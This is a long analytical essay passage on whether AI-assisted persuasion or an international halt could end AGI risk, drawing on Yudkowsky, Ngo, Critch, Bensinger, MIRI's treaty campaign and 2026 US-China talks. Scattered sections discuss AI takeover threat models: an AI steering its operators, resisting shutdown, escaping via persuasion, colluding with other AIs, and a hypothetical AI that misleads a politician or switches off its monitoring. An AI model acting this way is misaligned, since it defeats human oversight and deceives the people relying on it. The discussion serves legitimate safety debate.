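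Yudkowsky replied that a complicated technology is not necessarily easier to control, though he granted that a narrow supply chain for AI chips might help. He would have been more cheerful about a few great powers controlling AGI if making it more powerful brought no extra wealth, if better software couldn't keep reducing the hardware it needs, and if "the button on AGIs that destroyed the world was clearly labeled". He compared AGI to a machine that produces gold but sets the atmosphere on fire if somebody turns it up past an unmarked point. Governments that had agreed to a halt would have to give up the extra wealth every year, without being able to prove that the next increase in power would be the fatal one.

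This seems a stronger objection than the survival of the chips, because it concerns the decision itself. Ngo conceded that AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it is so much more useful, and said he did not yet have a concrete plan that excited him. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the conversation, said an agreement might fail without anyone openly breaking it. Governments could sign "a nice unenforced statement of AI safety principles" and then all build AGI dangerously anyway. Yudkowsky found this very plausible.

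### MIRI's turn to a treaty

Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, nevertheless came to put its hopes in politics. It had long considered the difficulties of an enforced international agreement so obvious that it put much more hope in a technical solution, using aligned AI to deal with the other builders, as it explained in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024). But by the end of 2020, its leaders had judged that the technical research programme they began in 2017 had largely failed, and they spent the next two years looking for something better.

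The change came in 2023. GPT-4 and its predecessor were more capable than some of MIRI's staff had expected, which made AGI seem closer, and the public proved more willing to listen. In March, *TIME* published Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which was the magazine's most visited page for a week. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the long computations that produce the most powerful models. He wanted the nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such runs. He wrote that such a large demand could succeed only if policymakers realised that business as usual meant their own children would die. His plan therefore depended on changing minds, but he was relying on people rather than AI to change them.

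Later that year the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a forum at the US Senate where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday. MIRI would not have predicted that at the start of the year. Its new main objective was an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of malicious or careless hands. As a way out, Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind enhancing human intelligence first, so that smarter people could work on alignment.

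MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* describes the aim as stopping frontier development "for a very long time". The following month, in its *2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI wrote that preventing disaster would require a worldwide shutdown. Its fallback for governments that weren't ready to order one was to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to. That would make persuasion easier, since an official can support having the switch without yet believing that anyone should use it.

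Lisa Thiergart, a colleague of Bourgon's at MIRI, disagreed with the new priorities. In a note to the strategy update, she argued that technical evidence aimed at government scientists and company leaders would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also expected influencing the laboratories to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years. Almost three years later, there is still no halt, so her caution about regulation was justified. Some readers worried instead that if alignment research appeared to go well for a few years, whether or not the progress was real, people who had staked their credibility on its being hopeless would struggle to be heard.

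By the end of 2024, MIRI had set up new teams for the campaign and had enough money for about two years. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument to general readers in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As a review in Lawfare explains, they argue that training a machine to succeed also trains it to want things, much as a chess program that lays traps and protects its queen can be described as wanting to win. They predict that companies will struggle to control what a superintelligence wants, and conclude that the world must not build one. MIRI's researchers have since drafted an international agreement for governments to adopt.

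MIRI called success through policy very unlikely, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work. A sympathetic outsider, in *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, called the campaign the "least-doomed strategy" within MIRI's view of the world. The writer saw almost no chance that humanity would give up the prize of AGI. He also worried that public disagreement between experts who call alignment nearly impossible and experts who call it achievable would give everyone else an excuse to ignore them all.

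### A reversal, or an exception used

MIRI's campaign is consistent with Yudkowsky's 2022 essay, which made an exception for a complete worldwide stop to hardware and software progress. The moratorium proposed in *TIME* would not have met that condition, because researchers could have kept improving algorithms without large training runs. MIRI's later objective comes closer, since it would halt all progress toward AI smarter than humans.

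Yudkowsky's forecast changed. In 2022 he wrote that every known pivotal act lay outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people will discuss seriously, and that he expected them to stay there. Nine months later, in a mass-market magazine, he called for a worldwide moratorium. MIRI then reported that the window had moved, partly because of ChatGPT's release. This complicates the example of the chatbot on Twitter, because an AI had helped change enough minds to alter MIRI's own strategy. But it did so by showing what it could do, and people supplied the arguments about what that meant. The shift in opinion has not yet produced the halt that both versions of Yudkowsky's argument require.

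### What leaders said in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the leaders of the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, were discussing superintelligence with each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in late September they agreed to create a channel for talks on AI safety. The White House also reported that they would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". They met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports Trump as saying that they shared a strong interest in superintelligence but did not go into a definition. An enforceable halt would need a definition, since inspectors have to know what they are looking for.

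China's most striking statement had come three days before that meeting, in an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay warned that an "intelligence explosion" could give AI goals that conflict with what people expect of it, and that humanity might not survive (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). According to Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk. But the essay did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. In September, Beijing had rejected Silicon Valley's warnings as "fearmongering", according to a column in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The columnist thought Beijing's more immediate fear was that people would use AI to tear society apart.

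Trump's position was just as mixed. On the day he met Xi, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). A day later, jacquesthibs notes, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". The only specific commitment, described by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, was that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's official record of the meeting is short and adds little.

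No binding halt exists. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions does not stop anyone from training a more powerful model, and the United States tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports to China just before the summit. So far, the guardrails resemble Shulman's unenforced statement of principles more than the agreement MIRI wants. They do show that both leaders are willing to discuss the subject, which few people would have predicted in 2022, but neither has yet decided to stop developing more powerful models.

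## The objection that an AI able to persuade the world would not be weak

An AI that argued better than any diplomat might persuade both leaders to make that decision. Yudkowsky thinks this would be no safer than letting an AI build machines, though the idea appeals partly because talking looks safer. In point 7 of his 2022 list, he denies that there is any "pivotal weak act", meaning a pivotal act that a passively safe AI could carry out.

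Yudkowsky's reasoning begins with the other builders, who don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who would like to stop them. If a careful team already knew how to stop them, it could do so today. It waits for an AI because it can't work out how by itself. An AI that can must be better than the team at something that decides the fate of the world, so the team's safety then depends on the AI's goals. In point 9, he compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which would melt down if people did not actively maintain its safety features.

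*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* argues more generally that an AI capable of a pivotal act can also find dangerous ways to do its task. For example, it has a reason to resist being switched off, because then it couldn't finish the task. The writer sees no obvious way to prevent such strategies in an AI that doesn't value human survival for its own sake.

Point 3 of Yudkowsky's list gives examples of AIs so dangerous that their makers have to get alignment right the first time. Most involve molecular machines or hacking, but one requires only that the AI can exchange messages with people and is smart enough to treat them as "manipulable machinery". Any AI that persuades people exchanges messages with them, and one good enough to change the policy of great powers might well be that smart.

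### What burning the GPUs measures

Yudkowsky uses burning all GPUs as a yardstick for the power that a pivotal act requires. In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, he described a way this might work: an AI would design tiny self-copying machines that spread through the open air and melt only GPUs. The machines would have to distinguish GPUs from everything else on Earth, so aligning the AI would take a huge amount of work. Yudkowsky had an easier act in mind, which he didn't name, but he thought burning all GPUs needed about the right amount of power. He later called it a mild overestimate of the power required.

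Yudkowsky also uses this yardstick to test safety proposals. If somebody proposes to keep an AI safe by letting it only answer questions, he asks how that would help to align an AI that could shut down every GPU in the world. For many proposals, either the restricted AI couldn't do anything so powerful, or an AI that could would not be easy to align.

Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agreed with Yudkowsky that no pivotal weak act exists, and proposed that many institutions make the change together. One result might be an "AI immune system", a far more secure internet with devices that disable any hardware running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs partly to be frank that such acts are scary, because a vague plan can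 easily sound less scary.

A plan to persuade the world should answer similar questions about what the AI would tell people, which people it would tell, and what they would then do to stop the other builders. But the yardstick applies less well to persuasion than to machines. Governments already have the power to enforce a halt, so the AI would only have to persuade them to use it, much as an aide can persuade a president to sign an order without having the strength of the army that carries it out.

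When Ngo suggested using an AI to speed up alignment research, Yudkowsky replied that this would be more dangerous than having it design molecular machines, because the AI might have to write code for other AIs and model human psychology "in tremendous detail". He expected the first workable alignment method, if anyone found one, to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects it didn't need. Developers could try to keep an AI that designs molecules ignorant of people, but an AI built to persuade people has to know about them.

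### The dilemma

Applied to persuasion, these points form a dilemma:

1. Either people can win a lasting halt with the arguments and influence they already have, or they can't.
2. If they can, they don't need an AI.
3. If they can't, the AI has to supply arguments or influence beyond any human's.
4. To do that, it has to predict how people will respond to its messages better than any person could.
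5. Its operators are people who read its messages, so it could steer them too.
6. An AI that can steer its operators is not passively safe. They can use it safely only if they have aligned it.

The fifth step relies on a comparison Yudkowsky often makes. Nobody can build an AI that drives red cars well but cannot drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. Its makers might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still know how. Persuading a foreign minister and persuading an engineer also have a lot in common. A LessWrong commenter similarly argued that an AI able to disrupt other laboratories' plans should be able to disrupt those of the laboratory that runs it.

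The dilemma counts only against the shortcut of avoiding the alignment problem by giving a harmless AI a job that consists of talking. It doesn't show that persuasion can't be pivotal, because changing minds would end the danger if it led to a lasting halt, whether people won that halt by ordinary campaigning without AI's help or a powerful, well-aligned AI won it.

The objection also leaves out things that people could do but haven't done, for lack of time, money or patience. An AI might do those without exceeding human ability at anything. Another commenter thought there should be hundreds of pleas, compromises and bargains to try with influential people before anyone concluded that the world needed nanotechnology, but didn't know how many of these people had already tried.

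### Whether usefulness comes before danger

Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), hopes for a "sweet spot", a stage at which AIs can greatly improve how we handle AI risk but can't yet disempower humanity. He suggests that they could act as negotiators, find deals that suit both sides and design ways to make promises verifiable. He thinks this might require less capable AIs than alignment research does. But he also says that an AI able to help much might already be able to take over, or that AI might improve too quickly for anyone to use the sweet spot.

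Not all of Carlsmith's AIs would be passively safe. A sponge, Yudkowsky's example of a safe and useless object, is harmless anywhere. But Carlsmith counts an AI as in the sweet spot if it can't take over given the precautions against it, so the same AI might be dangerous in a careless laboratory.

One participant in the LessWrong debate pointed out that even if AI improves gradually, it may become dangerous before it becomes useful, so there may never be a stage when it is both useful enough and safe. With persuasion, the danger seems more likely to come first. Getting one tired engineer to copy a file might be enough to start a disaster, but to end the acute risk period, an AI would have to get rival governments to give up, for many years, something they value.

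A laboratory could make the engineer harder to exploit with precautions such as requiring several people to approve anything risky. *Levels of superpersuasion* points out that prisoners generally can't talk their way out of prison, although prison security is imperfect. In the "AI box" experiments, Yudkowsky played an AI trying to persuade someone, by text alone, to release it. The paper gives these experiments little weight because the other players knew that they were emailing Yudkowsky and that no dangerous AI would escape if they gave in. This criticism is fair, but the comparison with prisons is reassuring only about AIs whose persuasive skill is roughly human.

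### Evidence instead of eloquence

A weak AI might change minds by finding facts. Suppose it searches a million records of other AIs at work and finds forty in which an AI switched off the software monitoring it. Officials can then read the forty records themselves. The AI has to be good at searching, but it doesn't need any special understanding of officials. Telescopes similarly changed what people believed about the planets without having any model of their users.

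This is a good answer to the claim that influence beyond any human's requires a superhuman understanding of people, but it leaves open whether the evidence would bring about a halt. In point 26, Yudkowsky imagines researchers discovering that a medium-strength AI is planning to kill everyone. In his scenario, if DeepMind refuses to run it, Facebook AI Research destroys the world two years later. He also expects many of the problems of superintelligence not to appear in weaker AIs, so evidence from weaker ones could leave out the most important failures. The swarm of OpenAI agents suggests that some alarming failures do appear early, though it did not persuade Amodei to support a halt.

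Accurate evidence can also mislead. According to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post from early 2026, AI persuasion may often consist of highlighting some pieces of evidence and ignoring others. The forty records would look less alarming next to forty thousand in which an AI noticed that the monitoring had failed and reported it. Officials would be less likely to be misled if other people could search the same million records with different tools.

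### Scale, patience and translation

An AI could also supply more ordinary conversation than people have time for. In a hypothetical case, one person would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, to spend twenty hours with each of 500 legislators. A small charity could pay for that, so an AI would add little. But spending two hours with each of ten million voters would take about 10,000 working years. An AI could hold those conversations in every language the voters speak and stay patient when answering the same question repeatedly.

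A well-informed person could handle any one of the AI's conversations. The AI would therefore not have to exceed human ability to do something that people haven't done, and the dilemma leaves out this possibility. The campaign could also begin before the first AGI, because weak AIs can already hold a conversation. In 2021, Yudkowsky expected that the world would have, at best, between three months and two years after the first AGI to carry out a pivotal act. Weak AIs could spend years on the campaign before that period began.

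More conversation may not bring about a halt, since many people who accept the danger build AI anyway because they expect their rivals to continue. An AI that is only weakly persuasive in each conversation may also still be powerful if it holds ten million of them. *Levels of superpersuasion* ranks persuasive power on a scale from below human to complete control of behaviour. Near the top is an AI as persuasive as history's most charismatic leaders, which speaks to each person separately and steers all of them toward one goal. The paper considers anything above that level unlikely to be possible, and doubts that even this AI would achieve much more than existing campaigns, which already tailor their messages to different groups. People may not differ enough for anyone to need more than about a hundred versions of a message.

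*Slightly super persuasion will do* is less reassuring. Its writer thinks an AI could take power by working through several human proxies, since many people in history have gained great power. A friend of the writer objected that power is mostly an efficient market, in which people notice strange events and push back. If the friend is right, people would probably also push back against an AI that campaigned for a halt, especially if a foreign government ran it.

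Mediating between governments takes less power than winning over the public. In the example of two governments with secret limits, the mediator that proposed ten inspections a year only had to compare two numbers. It could be quite weak, provided both sides trusted it with their limits. But it succeeded because both governments already wanted a halt and their limits overlapped. If one had refused any inspections, the mediator could only have reported that no deal was possible.

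### Persuasive skill without other skills

Perhaps an AI could be very persuasive but bad at everything else. One LessWrong commenter wrote that the most successful manipulators he knew seemed otherwise "dumb as rocks". If persuasion is a separate skill, a lab could build an AI that wins arguments but can't hack computers or design weapons.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed similarly about mathematics. Ngo thought an AI trained to prove theorems could become far better at it than people without acquiring any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky conceded that a shallow AI might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising many patterns and searching very deeply. But he warned that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how separate they are.

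However, an AI that has persuasion without the other skills keeps the one that should have been removed. A mathematical AI is safer without a talent for manipulation. But a manipulative AI that can't do engineering can get engineers to do the work, so it still fits Yudkowsky's description of an AI that operates people as machinery.

There may be a limit to what persuasion can achieve. *Levels of superpersuasion* expresses confidence that an AI could convince someone in five minutes that 2 + 2 = 4, but not that it could persuade them to kill their grandmother. A superhuman chess program that can use only half its pieces will lose to a mediocre player, and an AI that has only words may face a similar handicap. Human persuaders often succeed because they can also offer money, status or company. Rasputin had great influence over Russia's last tsar and tsarina, largely because they believed he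 could heal their son, but other people saw what was happening and murdered him.

A ceiling on how persuasive an AI can be would protect operators from an AI trying to escape, but it would also make it harder to persuade ministers who didn't want to give up AGI. The AI could be both safe and useful only if people would accept a halt mainly because the reasons for it are good, as they accept that 2 + 2 = 4. In that case, people could probably present the reasons themselves, and the AI would again contribute evidence or extra hours of work.

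### Checking an argument

It takes a while to find by hand the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633, but anyone can check in seconds that 89 × 97 = 8,633. If political arguments work the same way, an AI could find a case for a halt that nobody else had thought of, and people could check it before acting on it, without having to trust the AI.

In point 30, Yudkowsky denied that any such output could save the world. He argued that a plan people couldn't have made themselves must use facts they don't know, so they can't foresee all its results. If they could foresee all the results of everything the AI did, the AI would be much weaker than they are in that field. Christiano replied in point 19 of his disagreements that this is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argued that in virtually every field of research and development, checking a result is much easier than producing it.

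Part of the dispute is about whether people have to check what a persuader says or what effect it will have. A historian can find out whether a speech describes an old treaty correctly, but reading it more carefully won't show whether it will start a war. Yudkowsky compares the problem to showing someone from the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because they don't know the physics. He thinks people understand their own minds so poorly that they could examine a persuader's strategy and still not see why it worked.

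Christiano's point is strongest for the separate parts of a case, such as a draft treaty or a device meant to count chips. Lawyers can look for loopholes in the treaty and engineers can attack the device, so an AI could improve both without anybody having to trust it. The point is weaker for a whole campaign, because a campaign's effect depends on how millions of people and several governments react to one another.

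People also have to check what an AI tells them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* gives the hypothetical example of a busy politician who ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, after which the state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The politician learns to listen to the AI, which later falsely reports that a trusted adviser is disloyal. When asked for evidence of the adviser's loyalty, it gives the weakest it can find. This AI is not weak, since it is assumed to outperform people at every job they can do remotely. But its influence comes from having been right before, and a weaker AI could earn that kind of trust in a narrower field.

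Spot checks would give only limited protection. If a memo contains 200 claims and one is false, staff who check 20 at random have a 10% chance of finding it. Checking claims also would not reveal facts that the AI left out.

Other AIs could help with the checking. One LessWrong commenter proposed asking an AI for a textbook on alignment, equal to what ten copies of the mathematician Terence Tao could write in twenty years. Its operators would then reset it and ask for another, so they could compare textbooks it had written without seeing the others. Governments could ask for the case for a halt in the same way. Another commenter replied that talking its way past the operators seems much easier for an AI than solving alignment, so any AI able to write the textbook would already be dangerous. The 2026 post adds that different AIs might collude, and that an official who watches two trusted AIs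 disagree might start relying on one of them.

### Persuasion by an AI that is already aligned

One LessWrong commenter accepts that the persuader would be extremely powerful. In the commenter's proposal, developers would first use an aligned AGI to copy human minds into computers and run them at high speed. The copies would then build an AI that acts on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. If the developers had a long enough lead and worked quickly enough, this AI might never have to use force. It could persuade the world to step back, with superhuman skill but without deception or anything resembling mind control. The commenter called this a big ask, though a smaller one than building the AI in the first place.

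Here changing minds is the pivotal act, and it comes after people have solved the alignment problem. Yudkowsky thinks an AI with such complete knowledge of human wishes is far out of reach for a first attempt. He sets a much lower minimum, an AGI that carries out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Even if the developers succeeded, other governments would have trouble telling honest superhuman persuasion from manipulation, because in both cases an AI would be saying things that people found hard to resist. A government that feared manipulation might forbid its officials to listen, and then the AI would have to choose between waiting and using force.

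The commenter no longer recommends the plan. He now thinks alignment is too difficult for humanity to rely on aligned AI to prevent extinction. He would rather stop AI development and work on human enhancement until a later generation is better able to handle the problem.

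## Whether an agreement reached in many steps meets the definition

An international halt to AI development could count as a pivotal act even though it would take years of speeches, drafts, votes and inspections. Arbital defines the term by the size of an action's effect, and sets no limit on how many people take part or how long they need. This is broader than what people tend to picture, which is one laboratory doing one thing on one day. Arbital's own example of the fifty copied researchers involves building a brain scanner, running the copies, and waiting while they do decades or even centuries of research. One LessWrong commenter wrote that nothing about pivotal acts is inherently unilateral, and that an ordinary moratorium would be one if it actually helped, but doubted that it would last long enough with today's means of enforcement.

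### Critch's objection to acting alone

In the first of two posts about this in 2022, Critch argued that intending a forceful act does harm long before anyone carries it out. If a laboratory is known to be planning to burn everyone else's GPUs with its first AGI, its rivals will fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, so they will hurry to build AGI first. The laboratory also needs staff willing to destroy other companies' property and ignore national borders. Critch thought this should unnerve its chief executive, since an employee like that might slip out with a thumb drive and use an AGI for their own idea of the greater good.

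In the second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch kept the goal but changed who would pursue it. He would call it a pivotal act if one institution imposed the "AI immune system" on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it, even if the resulting equipment were the same. He thought the process would be safer, because it wouldn't change the whole world at once, and easier, because it would alarm fewer people. He admitted that it would require solving a great many coordination problems, and did not predict that humanity would solve them.

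In Critch's terms, a negotiated halt is a pivotal process. His objection to forceful acts also applies to some kinds of persuasion. A laboratory's plan to turn foreign voters against their government's AI programme would frighten that government and might make it speed the programme up. Openly helping two governments draft an inspection scheme threatens neither of them.

### Vague plans and forbidden subjects

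Besides monitoring, Yudkowsky's questions about who would run the immune system covered whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed it and whether this world dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens. He said nobody could judge whether Critch's proposal was less scary until Critch made it less vague. Filling in a missing detail, a commenter who had spent a career on hardware and software systems said they believed the pulse devices in Critch's example would need chemical warheads, so disabling a suspect computer would be much like firing a missile at it. A false alarm about a computer in China or Russia could then start a war.

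This criticism is a bigger problem for the immune system than for a treaty. Governments can write down exactly which training runs they forbid, which buildings inspectors may enter and what happens to a country that refuses. That penalty would probably involve force, so a precise treaty would also contain something scary. But its signatories would know in advance when to expect force, whereas a laboratory's plan to burn their GPUs would give them no say.

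Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes and said people should choose one if it turned out to be the most likely way to succeed. He objected to treating pivotal acts as too villainous to discuss. Even if humanity had only a 10% chance of needing one, he wanted people to spend years thinking about it rather than rush into it at the last minute.

He also distinguished a policy that is unlikely to cause harm from one that is unlikely to be followed by harm. His example was the US Food and Drug Administration, which blocked COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic. This reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but the lack of tests led to much more harm. Similarly, laboratories that renounced pivotal acts might cause fewer disasters themselves but still leave humanity exposed to somebody else's AGI.

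Bensinger also worried that every extra step and participant gives a plan another way to fail, and slows down careful developers who are already behind careless ones. A working halt would remove the second problem by stopping the careless developers too, but the problem would remain during negotiations, since training continues until governments sign.

Another commenter under Critch's post thought the attitudes of AI laboratories hardly mattered, because a laboratory with an aligned AGI could ask it whether to act alone or work through others, and the AGI would talk its owners out of the worse choice. Somebody replied that this argument overlooks a process in which nobody builds an autonomous AGI until people have solved alignment. The first commenter agreed, but thought a crash programme to solve alignment was much more likely to succeed. A halt of this kind would have to come early, without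 advice from an aligned AGI.

Bensinger and one of his opponents disagree mostly about how AI will develop and what institutions can do, not about words, so a better definition wouldn't bring them closer. Both would have welcomed a halt that worked, whatever it was called, but each thought the other's way of ending the danger was very unlikely to succeed. The opponent put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at roughly 2–5%. Bensinger gave about the same figure for the chance that, if anything saves the future, it will be a pivotal process.

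### Whether small changes add up

Bensinger's opponent also complained that the term hides the value of many small shifts. The opponent read Arbital's definition to mean that people may not even consider a process with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers a year to take safety seriously.

A similar complaint appeared under the LessWrong post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (Raemon, 2022), which had asked people to stop stretching the term. A commenter answered that it would be better to stop using the term, because it nudges people toward heroic actions, and complex systems mostly don't become safe through heroism. Engineers protect a nuclear power plant by intervening in many places and adding layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't lead to the next.

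Small improvements can add up. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of disaster, and fifty measures each remove 4% of the remaining risk. The first measure raises the chance of survival from 10% to 13.6%, which nobody would call pivotal. All fifty together reduce the risk to 0.9 × 0.96⁵⁰, or about 12%, so the chance of survival rises to 88%. That is nearly the improvement from 10% to 90% in Arbital's deck of cards, although no single measure comes close to it.

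*Continuity Assumptions*, a LessWrong post, includes "weak acts" and "pivotal acts" in a list of sharp contrasts. In what it calls "Discrete World", trends and alignment techniques that hold on one side of such a boundary usually fail on the other. If actions instead have effects of every size, any boundary between pivotal and ordinary acts is partly a matter of choice. Arbital gives no cutoff, and defends this kind of rough judgement by arguing that nobody can put solid numbers on what each project would achieve.

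The calculation with fifty measures assumes that each one reduces the danger whether or not the others work, which may not be true of changing developers' minds. If a fifth of the remaining unconcerned developers came to take safety seriously each year, about 11% would still be unconcerned after ten years. In most industries that would be a great success, but any of them might build a misaligned AGI. Bensinger compares a good outcome to a lock that needs a very specific key, and a key with most of its teeth in the right place doesn't open it.

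Many small changes can amount to a pivotal act if they lead to a decision. A campaign may win over one legislator at a time with no effect on the danger until it has a majority and the legislature bans dangerous AI development. Raemon says a plan can be worth pursuing as part of "a constellation of plans" that might work together, but many vague plans don't end the acute risk period even in combination. Anyone proposing many small shifts therefore has to explain how those shifts would eventually stop every developer.

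### What Arbital's text requires

Arbital describes the copying of the fifty researchers as a hinge because the best strategy changes drastically afterwards. Its contrasting example is robotic cars all malfunctioning at once and running people over. Humanity would recover, and AI researchers would face the same problem as before. By this standard, a halt would have to change what governments and laboratories should do next and greatly improve the odds of a good outcome.

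The argument about pools of many inputs concerns how easily a contribution could be replaced. Suppose a treaty takes effect only if five governments sign it. Each signature is only one of five, but the treaty fails without it. An AI's contribution can be indispensable in the same way. If diplomats had failed for ten years to find an inspection scheme that all five governments would accept, and an AI found one, its contribution would resemble Arbital's brain scanner. If the AI had only drafted speeches that the diplomats' staff could have written, its work would be just one of the pool's many inputs, however good the speeches were.

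The act also has to stop the danger, not just slow it down. Arbital's list refers to preventing "all hostile superintelligences", so an agreement that left out one capable country would not meet the definition.

The preference for preventing them "only temporarily" is a reason not to dismiss treaties because they expire. But Raemon objects to using "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replied that such a delay can count if it comes with a plan for using the time to reach a good outcome. Six years would be enough if a second plan would succeed as long as humanity survived that long. Otherwise the delay has to last as long as necessary. The commenter preferred an open-ended delay, because predictions that researchers will achieve something new within a fixed number of years often fail. Raemon agreed with the condition, and added that people who had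 called delays pivotal without such a plan were surprised to learn of it.

Bostrom writes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration to halt the development of superintelligence, but appear to favour building it eventually. He objects that a halt has downsides too. They claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and he answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody does, since most people who ever lived are already dead.

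The other entry that should discourage a quick "no" is the world government with a powerful monitoring regime, which Arbital calls borderline without giving a reason. The reason may be that such a government might fail, or that it would only hold the danger back without teaching anyone how to align an AI. Both doubts would also apply to a halt. But the entry doesn't mean that political measures are inherently too weak. Under the older definition, one LessWrong reader concluded that destroying every chip factory on Earth with nuclear weapons would also be borderline. If that is right, a drastic physical act can be in the same position as a political one, since both stop people from building AGI but don't make AGI safe.

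### Four cases

Suppose an AI writes articles and advertisements in favour of a halt and sends them to a hundred million people. Journalists, campaigners, books and alarming incidents are already influencing the same people's opinions. If a halt would raise humanity's chance of survival by fifty percentage points, and the campaign raised the chance of a halt from 5% to 7%, the campaign would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. That is worth having, but it is the same size as the improvement from 50% to 51% that Arbital does not count as pivotal. A campaign could still qualify if it reached people whom nobody else could reach, and their votes produced a halt that would otherwise have failed. Its organisers would need good evidence for expecting this, because the organisers of almost any campaign could claim the same.

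If American voters turned against AGI and Congress banned it, the best strategy would change, because American companies would no longer be racing and diplomats could negotiate with a ban already in force. But Chinese developers are close behind and could carry on. The ban might delay AGI by a year, and it would be pivotal only if the United States also stopped developers elsewhere, for example by using its influence over the supply of chips. It would still be a very large step towards a wider agreement, and perhaps a necessary one.

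In a treaty without inspection, every capable government promises to stop, but none can tell whether the others have kept the promise. A government that suspects a rival of cheating has a reason to keep a secret programme as insurance, and an honest government has no good way to prove that it doesn't have one. The treaty therefore changes the best strategy much less than its text suggests. Even if every signatory complied, their planners would have to prepare for the possibility that one had not. The treaty doesn't qualify as it stands, though it could be a useful stage in a pivotal process if the parties added inspections later.

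**An inspected halt that lasts thirty years.** This is the only one of these cases that meets the definition by itself, provided that the halt covers every capable actor and that people use the time for alignment research. Suppose the chance of a good outcome without a halt is 10%. During the thirty years, researchers have a 60% chance of learning to align AGI, and if they succeed, the chance of a good outcome rises to 90%. If they fail, it remains 10%. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10%, or 58%. These figures are invented to illustrate how much depends on the research. If nobody did any, the halt would give everyone thirty more years but leave the chance of a good outcome at 10%, and thirty years would hardly count on a scale of a billion.

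A renewable treaty would be better, because researchers wouldn't have to finish by a fixed date. It would come closer to a halt that lasts as long as necessary, though each renewal would give governments another chance to leave.

A halt can meet the definition even if the AI's contribution to it does not. If people negotiated the agreement themselves and used AI only to translate documents, the halt would be pivotal but the translation would not. If the governments would have refused to sign without an inspection scheme that only the AI had found, the AI's work would also be pivotal, even though thousands of people did the rest.

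## Whether agreements hold when the means to break them remain

Governments that signed an inspected halt would keep their engineers and could rebuild their data centres if they changed their minds. Arms control has a long record of similar promises, because a country that gives up a weapon rarely forgets how to make it. Ngo, Yudkowsky and Shulman drew different lessons from that record in their late 2021 conversation.

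In a published exchange with Yudkowsky, Ngo said he expected AI to become easier to control as people understood it better. He cited nuclear weapons as a precedent, because a government that understands uranium enrichment knows what to watch. Yudkowsky replied that countries had also learned specific things about biological weapons and written specific treaties, which failed. Shulman, Yudkowsky's source for this, blamed the lack of verification, meaning any way for the parties to check that the others were keeping the agreement. He said the great powers had not cared enough about biological weapons to insist on verification, but had insisted on it for nuclear and chemical weapons, where it worked.

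### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it set up no inspection body. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia now holds the veto the Soviet Union had. The treaty also permits work on dangerous germs for protective purposes. Shulman considered this "defensive" research basically as bad as the offensive kind.

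President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969, before the treaty existed. His advisers had concluded that the weapons were unreliable on the battlefield, that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and that American research might give poorer countries a cheap way to kill millions. No inspectors forced the decision, and it has lasted for more than fifty years, although American laboratories could have resumed the work at any time.

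The Soviet Union signed the treaty and expanded its biological weapons programme, which Shulman called the largest ever. The government hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The authorities blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

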